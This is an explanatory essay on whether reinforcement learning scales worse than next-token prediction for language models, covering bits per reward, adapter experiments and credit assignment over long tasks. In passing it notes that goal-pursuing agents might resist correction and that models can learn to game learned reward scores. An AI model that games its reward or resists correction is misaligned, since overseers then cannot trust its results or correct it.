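# Does reinforcement learning scale worse than self-supervised prediction?

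## Two ways of training a model, and what "scaling worse" can mean

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main kinds of training. In self-supervised prediction, a model learns without human labels to predict held-back parts of its data, which for a language model means the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers begin with a long stage of prediction, called pretraining, and then apply RL to the resulting model. Both kinds of training produce better models with more computing power, or compute. Researchers disagree about whether RL improves a model less than prediction does for the same compute, partly because "scaling worse" can mean several things.

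### Prediction: a target at every token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, lays out the pretraining procedure. The developer starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model), takes a sequence from the data, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. A loss measures how badly the model did, and a small change to the weights then makes the true sequence more probable. The loss is the cross-entropy:

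$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. Each term is one token's surprisal, which rises as the probability the model gave that token falls. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token given a probability of 1/100 has about 6.6 bits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the fourth.

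A model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is its average prediction error on text it has never seen, so lower is better. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes few bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats prediction and compression as equivalent. He thinks most other training methods harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

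A maths problem shows what this means in practice. It comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason. For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x.$$

Suppose the pretraining data includes a web page with a full solution. The solution sets y = √(a + x), so that y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting gives y² − x² = x + y, so y = x + 1 and therefore x² + x + 1 − a = 0. Only one root is nonnegative, so the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

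In pretraining, every token on that page is a target. After "y = x +" the page has "1", and if the model predicted something else, training corrects that prediction. A solution of 200 tokens gives 200 corrections, and a single pass through the network is enough to compute them all. The procedure doesn't check whether the mathematics is right, so a page with a wrong solution would train the model in the same way.

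### Reinforcement learning: one reward after a long answer

RL comes from a more general setting. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy, receives a reward and a new state, and repeats. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies this description to text generation. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible action. Adding the chosen token to the old state gives the new one. The reward is zero at every step except the last.

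For the maths problem, the model now gets only the question and has to write its own attempt, called a rollout. An intermediate version of DeepSeek's model squared the equation twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The four roots of that equation add up to zero, but only one of them solves the original. The model then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. When the rollout ends, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns pass or fail, which is called a verifiable reward. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the two standard cases as known answers in mathematics and test suites in programming.

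Training tries to maximise the expected reward J(θ), taken over prompts x from a set D and over the model's own answers y. The policy-gradient formula tells the developer which way to move the weights:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The model samples some answers, and training then raises the log-probability of every token in each answer in proportion to R, the reward for the whole answer. The sum in the formula is the same sum of log-probabilities as in the cross-entropy loss. If people had written the answers and every R were 1, the formula would be next-token prediction. RL differs because the model writes its own training text and a single reward multiplies the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer.

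In practice, developers first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same question. As Han and Hu explain, a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, subtracted the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divided by the standard deviation. The model also earned reward for using the right format, but if we count only the reward for correct answers and 4 of the 16 rollouts pass, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

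A rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536. Every token in it gets the same weight, whether it belongs to a decisive step or an idle remark. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), this uniform weighting makes credit assignment, or working out which actions earned the reward, harder. Generation is also slow because a model has to write an answer one token at a time, whereas it can score the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

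### The present training sequence

Nobody trains a language model by RL alone. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the number of possible actions is enormous and a model with random weights almost never earns a reward. RL therefore starts from a model that prediction has already made competent. Usually, pretraining produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues prediction on chosen examples of good answers, and RL with verifiable rewards comes last.

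The order of these stages varies in practice. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one recipe in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest of its six models on 15.1 trillion tokens, which took most of the compute, and then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of better-chosen data in a "mid-training" stage with the same objective. Next, the team used RL to train five separate experts, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model. It finished with a round of SFT to fill the remaining gaps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the more familiar order, with SFT first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL, starting with a little SFT, then RL, then more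 of each.

### From game-playing agents to reasoning models

RL's early successes were in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go players, then improved through RL. Its successor AlphaZero learned a stronger policy from self-play alone. Agents for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 followed in 2019.

Developers took a different approach with language models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the bulk of it and RL as the cherry on top, and for some years developers trained language models in roughly that way. OpenAI's GPT series relied on pretraining. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' loss falls along a smooth power law as model size, data and compute grow, which gave laboratories a reason to spend more. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of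 RL for Frontier Models* that from 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled pretraining, with a tiny amount of other training on top.

In 2024 the emphasis moved to RL that trains a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 appeared late that year and DeepSeek's model in January 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's figures that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training. Pretraining has since picked up again, so a judgment based on any single year would soon have been out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

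### Five meanings of "scales worse"

"Scaling worse" can mean that RL extracts less information per unit of compute than prediction does. A model trained on prediction has something to learn from at each token, while a model trained with RL may generate tens of thousands of tokens for a single pass or fail. Ord's argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* starts from this contrast.

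Needing more compute to reach a given level of skill does not imply that performance climbs more slowly as compute grows. Suppose RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as prediction to reach any given level of skill. On a graph against the logarithm of compute, its curve would sit four powers of ten to the right and have the same slope. The curve would be flatter only if that multiple grew as training went on. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that RL's curve is flat. He estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that RL training typically needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to answer. That makes RL's slope half as steep as the slope for inference, but it doesn't compare RL with pretraining.

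RL could also have a lower ceiling, meaning the performance that a fitted curve approaches with unlimited compute. Researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to RL runs and estimate the ceiling from its upper end. Shen and colleagues warn that only very long runs can establish the ceiling, because a short run covers just the part where the curve is still rising. A curve that rises steeply at first can still have a low ceiling. Prediction also has a limit, since some of what people write next is unpredictable and this puts a floor on loss, but that floor is hard to translate into a cap on ability.

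Another complaint is that RL is harder to predict and to keep stable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trace this to two features of RL. First, pretraining data stay fixed, whereas an RL agent's experience changes whenever its policy does. Second, designers often choose rewards ad hoc, so average reward may jump or stall where cross-entropy would change smoothly. Part of the difficulty comes from the metric, since performance became much more predictable when the researchers scored their agents by simulated tournaments instead of average reward.

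Lastly, RL may run short of verifiable tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, states that a verifiable reward needs a verifiable task, and that a program mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. A learned reward model can stand in, but it adds cost, and the model being trained can learn to game its scores. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes a "verification data-wall". Text is more plentiful, but developers no longer rely only on what people have written. About 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data were synthetic.

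A method can do worse on one of these measures and better on another. DeepSeek's first RL run, on a base model with no SFT, lasted 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, so it used roughly 5.3 million graded answers, far fewer than the trillions of targets in pretraining. Over that run, the model's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. So RL can receive little information and still quickly improve the skill it rewards, at least when it starts from a good base model. The result also depends on which score is used. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL kept raising pass@1, but for the larger models it hardly changed pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

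### Why it matters whether the best systems are agents

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that pursue goals through actions and might therefore resist correction or find harmful ways to reach a goal. If prediction alone produced the most capable systems, those systems might not need to be agents. Developers could build predictors that answer questions or give probabilities without pursuing goals, and several proposals for safer AI rest on that hope. But if the highest capability requires RL on long tasks, developers who use only prediction will fall behind, and competition will favour systems that were rewarded in training for completing tasks.

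But whether a system is an agent is a separate question from how a developer trained it. Prediction can produce agents. In mid-training, before any RL, the *K2-Horizon* models learned to predict the next token in records of agents at work. In the chess experiments, a model trained only to predict the next move in human games already had a policy for choosing moves. RL can also train a predictor. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* describes a family of methods that make next-token prediction the rewarded task.

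## How much information a reward carries

The simplest argument that RL must scale badly is based on how many bits of information a model receives in training. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that an hour of RL offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining. The arithmetic mostly holds up, but it is much less clear that a model must learn little from few bits, and several experiments suggest otherwise.

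### Bits per token

GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. Ord treats this as the most a model could learn from one token at the very start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits from each token.

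He checks the last figure against GPT-4's size. His estimates of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens imply about 3 bits of storage per token. But a network can't fill all its storage with knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by Thinking Machines Lab and written by its chief scientist, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, cites evidence that networks can hold about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have retained at most 0.2 bits per training token.

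For RL, suppose the reward is pass or fail and the model passes with probability p. A pass has a surprisal of −log₂ p and a failure has a surprisal of −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the entropy of the reward:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5, a pass and a failure each carry 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit per rollout, which is the maximum. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, so passes add 0.066 bits to the average. Failures are much more common, but each carries so little information that they add only 0.014 bits. The total is about 0.08 bits per rollout.

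One might hope that a long rollout teaches more than this, since the model computes a gradient at every token. Schulman shows why it doesn't. The policy-gradient update from one rollout is G = S·A, where S is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the baseline. The model could compute S without ever seeing a grade, because S depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Anything that G reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore come through A:

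$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the update and the reward function, given the training so far. With a pass/fail reward and a fixed baseline, the right side is H(p), regardless of rollout length or model size. Schulman limits the claim to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each attempt.

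Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for the period of OpenAI's o1. At p = 0.5 that gives 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than 3 bits. At p = 0.01 the gap is about 370,000-fold. If pretraining leaves only 0.2 bits per token in the model, the gaps shrink to about 2,000-fold and 25,000-fold, still within Ord's range. For harder tasks he assumes a million output tokens per attempt, citing tests by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million tokens per task, input included.

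The gap probably widens as training goes on, because harder tasks need longer rollouts. If rollouts grow from 10,000 tokens to a million, the information per token falls a hundredfold, which could flatten RL's scaling curve as well as shift it to the right. Ord separately uses OpenAI's benchmark results to argue that the curve is flat, and that argument doesn't depend on counting bits.

### Why difficulty has to track ability

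Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, extended the argument in late 2025. He writes information per unit of compute as samples per unit of compute times bits per sample. Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per unit of compute. Patel adds that each sample also carries few bits for most of training, even when an answer is only one token long.

His example is the sentence "The sky is". An untrained model that learns by prediction is given the next word, "blue", and adjusts towards it. Under RL, the model might guess "halcyon" and learn only that this was wrong, then try "serendipity", and continue for roughly 100,000 guesses. The formulas give the following yields, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

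| p | Bits from seeing the answer, −log₂ p | Bits from pass or fail, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel plots these curves with p on a logarithmic scale, reasoning that each tenfold improvement takes about the same compute. On that scale, RL matches prediction only in a thin slice at the end of training. Scaling laws don't quite support this choice, because under a power law each tenfold improvement takes a fixed multiple of the compute already used. The last improvements therefore take most of the compute, so the thin slice matters more than his graph suggests.

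A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast correctly objected that the comparison ignores how many answers are possible. If there are only two, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so pass/fail feedback teaches as much as being told the answer. When answers are long, as with proofs, a failed attempt teaches little because ruling it out leaves nearly all the others.

Low pass rates also make training noisy. DeepSeek's scheme, for example, samples 16 rollouts per question. If the model passes 1% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in about 85% of cases, and the model learns nothing from the question. When exactly one rollout passes, it receives a weight of about 3.9, more than twice the weight of each success when four pass.

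So RL learns fastest on tasks that the model passes about half the time, and the tasks have to get harder as the model improves. Patel uses this to explain why ordering tasks by difficulty is often essential in RL but not especially helpful in pretraining. It also explains the long success of self-play, since an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the win rate near 50%. Pretraining and extra inference compute help by raising the pass rate, though tasks the model never passes pose the separate problem of exploration. Ord points out that rewards also carry little information when the pass rate is very high. A developer trying to raise reliability above 99% again gets only 0.08 bits per rollout, this time because failures are rare.

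### A test with small adapters

If RL conveys few bits, a small change to the model should be able to hold them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, offers a way to check. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product makes the correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a constant, and the rank, meaning the inner dimension that B and A share, sets how many numbers training can change.

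Thinking Machines Lab compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and searched for a good learning rate for each. It ran SFT on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, and RL on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. The main RL runs started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B because Alibaba's Qwen models had been pretrained on data that improved their maths, which would have made it harder to tell what the models learned from RL.

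In SFT, the medium and low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning until a point that depended on their rank, then fell behind. In RL, even rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters to store them in. When the team trained the Qwen3-8B base model on a larger and harder set of problems, the learning curves for different ranks were again almost identical, including on AIME problems outside the training set.

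This result is consistent with the bit count but only weakly tests it. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest adapter could hold nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could have conveyed, so the experiment would have come out the same if the model had learned ten times more from RL than Schulman's bound allows.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides a much tighter test. It introduces an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number by projecting a short vector through fixed random matrices and sharing it across layers. With 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%.

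The training run graded up to 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes). The 13 parameters contain 208 bits, so the learning that produced the 15-point gain fit into a tiny fraction of even the small amount of information that RL supplied.

Some of that gain may have come from adjusting to the test format, because the same model, before this training, scored 88% on GSM8K in the paper's other set of experiments, which used different settings. The results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. Across six maths tests in that second set, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already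 had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics.

### From few bits to little learning

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either method. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters.

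Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, bases his reply to Ord on this difference. He at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, then became puzzled that RL kept working. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he observes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten. He attributes this to RL's higher ratio of signal to noise. Pretraining supplies many bits, but most are irrelevant to the task, while RL supplies one bit that indicates whether the model succeeded. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, for example, a handful of tokens may decide whether the answer is right, and the rest are phrasing and notation.

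The contrast is sharper late in pretraining. Patel gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". No model can reliably predict the next word, yet training still pushes it towards whatever colour the writer chose. As the model learns what is predictable, a growing share of its corrections come from unpredictable details like this one.

The reward bit also becomes noisy in the gradient, because the update applies it to every token in the rollout. Millidge acknowledges that policy gradients have high variance. Morris and colleagues explain that repetition averages out this noise. Over many fresh attempts, the features that lead to success keep appearing with high rewards, while irrelevant features appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their effects cancel. SFT on a fixed worked solution offers no such contrast, so the model has to learn the phrasing along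 with the method, which would explain why SFT did so badly with 13 parameters.

Another part of Millidge's case is weaker. He notes that SFT on a model's own successful attempts does worse than RL, even though SFT computes a loss at every token. But because the model wrote those tokens itself, the only new information in the selected attempts is that they passed, which RL also has. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether dense information is mostly noise.

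A low ratio of signal to noise also doesn't stop prediction from working at scale. In September 2026, Millidge discussed RL's success with Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, in a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Schulman recalled an early intuition at OpenAI that next-token prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the parts that mattered made up so little of the loss that noise would drown them, but prediction worked anyway.

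Millidge also concedes to Ord that RL still faces a shortage of bits and can only solve tasks that require a small change to the model. It could not teach a model a language from scratch. Game-playing agents that started from nothing needed millions of hours of play, and he thinks the same shortage explains why larger networks helped them little. Language models escape it because prediction has already taught them most of what they need. In the September discussion, as 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation, Millidge said that mid-training on synthetic reasoning data already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final RL checkpoint. Such training gives RL a usable pass rate and leaves less of the model for it to change.

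If that is right, the shortage should limit what RL teaches, and Ord guesses that it limits breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL, which deepens the skills that developers select. He cites DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually impeded learning another. Millidge also expects RL's gains to be uneven, and O'Neill said that RL changes the weights so little that it preserves older abilities but adds little new knowledge. However, Schulman reported that training on verifiable tasks also improves performance on tasks that are harder to verify, which he thought nobody had much reason to expect. We can't predict how far that transfer will go by counting bits.

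### Making the signal denser

A reward carries at most one bit per rollout when developers grade only pass or fail, as they usually do, but they could grade differently, for example by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

Process rewards score the steps of an attempt as well as its result. If a rollout starts well and then goes wrong, a process-reward model can still give the good beginning a high score. A value function estimates the final reward partway through, so a hopeless attempt can be stopped early. Both depend on judging unfinished work reliably. Patel notes that this has been hard to do for language models and cites DeepSeek's experience.

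Many environments already provide more information than a grade. A program that fails a test usually returns an error message, but ordinary RL discards the message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method that uses it. After the model makes an attempt, a copy of the model with the feedback in its prompt serves as a teacher, and training moves the original model's next-token predictions towards the teacher's. On hard pass/fail problems, this method needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the model writes a second answer after reading criticism of its first, then learns to produce the improved answer without the criticism.

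On-policy distillation gives the most frequent feedback because it grades every token. The student model writes its own rollout, as in RL, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability that it would have written each token at the same position. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a small model treats a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of thought. It doesn't penalise the final wrong answer, because that answer follows naturally from the preceding text.

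In reported experiments, on-policy distillation needed much less compute than RL. Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 GPU hours of RL to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab ran a more direct comparison. It trained a base model with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 gradient steps, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

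That experiment gives a rough measure of how much extra bits help learning. A signal at every token of a rollout thousands of tokens long should carry thousands of times more information than a single grade. The saving was far smaller than that, so most of the extra bits contributed nothing to learning. Denser feedback doesn't always help. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple, describes it as unclear when the per-token signal helps and when it does harm.

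The comparison also doesn't show that distillation could replace RL, because the teacher had learned its skill through RL. Thinking Machines Lab interprets RL as mainly a search for strategies. On this view, most of the compute goes into trying things out, and another model can then learn a good strategy with little compute because it doesn't have to repeat the search. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the leading training recipes of 2026 follow this pattern. Developers use RL to train several specialist models and then distil them into one general model, so they use RL's sparse signal once per specialism and the general model learns from distillation's dense signal.

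## Assigning credit and finding rewards over long tasks

Long tasks make RL harder in two ways that counting bits doesn't capture. When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm has to determine which of the attempt's many actions deserve credit. Until an attempt succeeds, there is no credit to assign, and the first success can take a very long time if every step has to go right. Prediction avoids both problems because the training text supplies a target at every position, however long the text is. A good base model eases both problems for RL, and theorists have begun to work out by how much.

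### Noise from actions that don't matter

Suppose a task consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, each controlled by its own adjustable weight and each starting as a coin flip. Only one choice affects the reward, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Nothing marks which choice that is.

The policy gradient multiplies each choice's log-probability gradient by the advantage of the whole rollout. Here the log-probability gradient is +0.5 for a yes and −0.5 for a no. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. At the choice that matters, the gradient and the advantage always have the same sign, so the update is +0.25, towards "yes". At each of the other 49 choices, the signs match only by chance, so the update can be +0.25 or −0.25. A single rollout therefore changes each of the 49 irrelevant weights by as much as the relevant one.

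Averaging over rollouts reduces this noise, but it takes 49 rollouts to bring the noise across all the weights down to the size of the signal, and it would take 4,999 with 5,000 choices.

The same thing happens with any policy. At each step, the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the actions the model might take, whatever came before. Contributions from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

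$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2,\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the steps are alike and the advantages stay about the same size, doubling the length of a task doubles the variance of the estimate.

But counting tokens overstates the problem for language models. A yes-or-no choice that the model makes the same way 99% of the time adds about 25 times less variance than a coin flip. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that most tokens are close to certain given the text before them, and only a few are pivotal. So a rollout of 10,000 tokens may be only as noisy as a much shorter series of uncertain choices, and training the base model to write fluently has already removed much of the noise.

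Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes some more of the noise. In the 50-choice task, using the pass rate p as the baseline multiplies the noise at each irrelevant choice by 1 − p. This reduces the noise by a factor of 10 when the model passes 90% of the time and a factor of 2 at 50%, but only 1.01 at 1%, so baselines help least on the hardest tasks.

Comparing attempts at the same question, as DeepSeek did, gives each question its own baseline. Suppose a model passes one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A shared baseline of 0.5 would reward nearly every attempt at the easy question just because the question was easy. Separate baselines cut the average squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.09. But every token in a rollout still shares one advantage, so the variance grows with the rollout's length.

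### Value functions and accumulating errors

A value function can give each step its own advantage. Let V(s) be the expected final reward from a partial attempt s. The advantage of a step is then the change in value that it causes:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the 50-choice task, V stays at 0.5 until the choice that matters, then jumps to 1 or drops to 0. The other 49 steps get an advantage of zero, so they add no noise.

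*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that these advantages are safe to use as step rewards, even if they come from a different policy. The changes in value over an attempt add up to the final reward minus the starting value. Since the starting value is constant, a policy that maximises this total also maximises the final reward. The proof also covers tasks with random transitions. Rewarding each step with the expected final reward, instead of the change in it, can produce a worse policy.

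V is hard to estimate. One way is to run new continuations from each step and count how many succeed. At a pass rate of 50%, 25 continuations give a standard error of 0.1, so scoring all 50 steps of one attempt at that precision would take 1,250 extra partial rollouts. Training a network to estimate V takes less compute, but the network's errors then enter the updates.

Those mistakes can build up over a long task. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agents, learns Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. It usually does so by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards a target that contains another estimate:

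$$y = r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. An error in the estimate for s′ passes into the estimate for s, then into the estimate for the state before s. If each step adds an error e in the same direction, the estimate 1,000 steps from the end is off by 1,000e. The targets in next-token prediction come from the data, so they don't accumulate errors this way.

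Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built a "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The training data covered the lock evenly, so the agent didn't have to explore.

They compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, which adds up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. On the longest lock, this shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 to 64. One-step learning deteriorated faster as the lock got longer. It matched its own targets about as well as the 64-step version did, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

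The researchers then tested offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, on four simulated robotics tasks. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely at one that involves moving eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% despite more data, and a network 35 times larger did not fix this.

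Shortening the horizon helped. Multi-step targets and splitting the policy into one part that chooses subgoals and another that chooses the actions to reach them each improved results on many tasks. Only SHARSA, a method that does both, and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered all of them.

This is good evidence that Q-learning scales badly with horizon, but weaker evidence that prediction would do better. Behavioural cloning, one of the four standard methods, predicts the recorded action given the goal. It also failed at the eight cubes until the researchers split its policy in two. Prediction can therefore also fail on long tasks, when the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way.

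The result also doesn't apply directly to language models. DeepSeek's training used the actual final reward and no value function, so errors couldn't build up through a chain of estimates, but it had the high variance described above. Multi-step targets fall between these two approaches, since using more real rewards reduces the accumulated error but adds noise.

### Are outcome rewards harder to learn from?

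Jia and colleagues argue that learning from a grade for the outcome alone is mostly not much harder than learning from grades for each step of a solution, at least when a good dataset already exists. Developers have spent heavily on grading individual steps because they believed that outcome grades were much harder to learn from.

They consider a fixed set of n attempts, each with only its total reward. The learner fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then treats the fitted rewards as if a grader had supplied them. For any policy π, the error in its estimated performance is bounded by

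$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Ĵ and J are the expected rewards of the policy π under the fitted and the true reward functions, T is the number of steps, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The true reward function must be among the candidates. C_sa measures how well the data cover individual state-action pairs. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data does.

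Surprisingly, C_sa is enough. When many attempts pass through the same state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. If the fitted rewards gave one step too much credit and another too little, the errors could cancel in some totals but would make others wrong. Having only outcomes therefore increases the data requirement by a factor polynomial in the length of the task, though that factor may still be large. In this bound, the data requirement grows with T³, which is 125,000 for 50 steps.

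The theorem is much weaker for language models, because the state is the whole text so far, and two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, covering individual states therefore means covering entire attempts, which can be exponentially harder. The theorem also doesn't address how to collect good attempts.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that gathers its own data and receives only outcome rewards. The number of attempts it needs grows with T³ and with the task's "coverability", which is low if a single distribution of experience would cover every situation that any candidate policy might reach. Under these conditions, outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards. But if a policy may choose freely between two tokens at each of 50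 positions, coverability is 2⁵⁰, so for text the guarantee requires a much more restricted set of policies. The general algorithm also requires an optimisation that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

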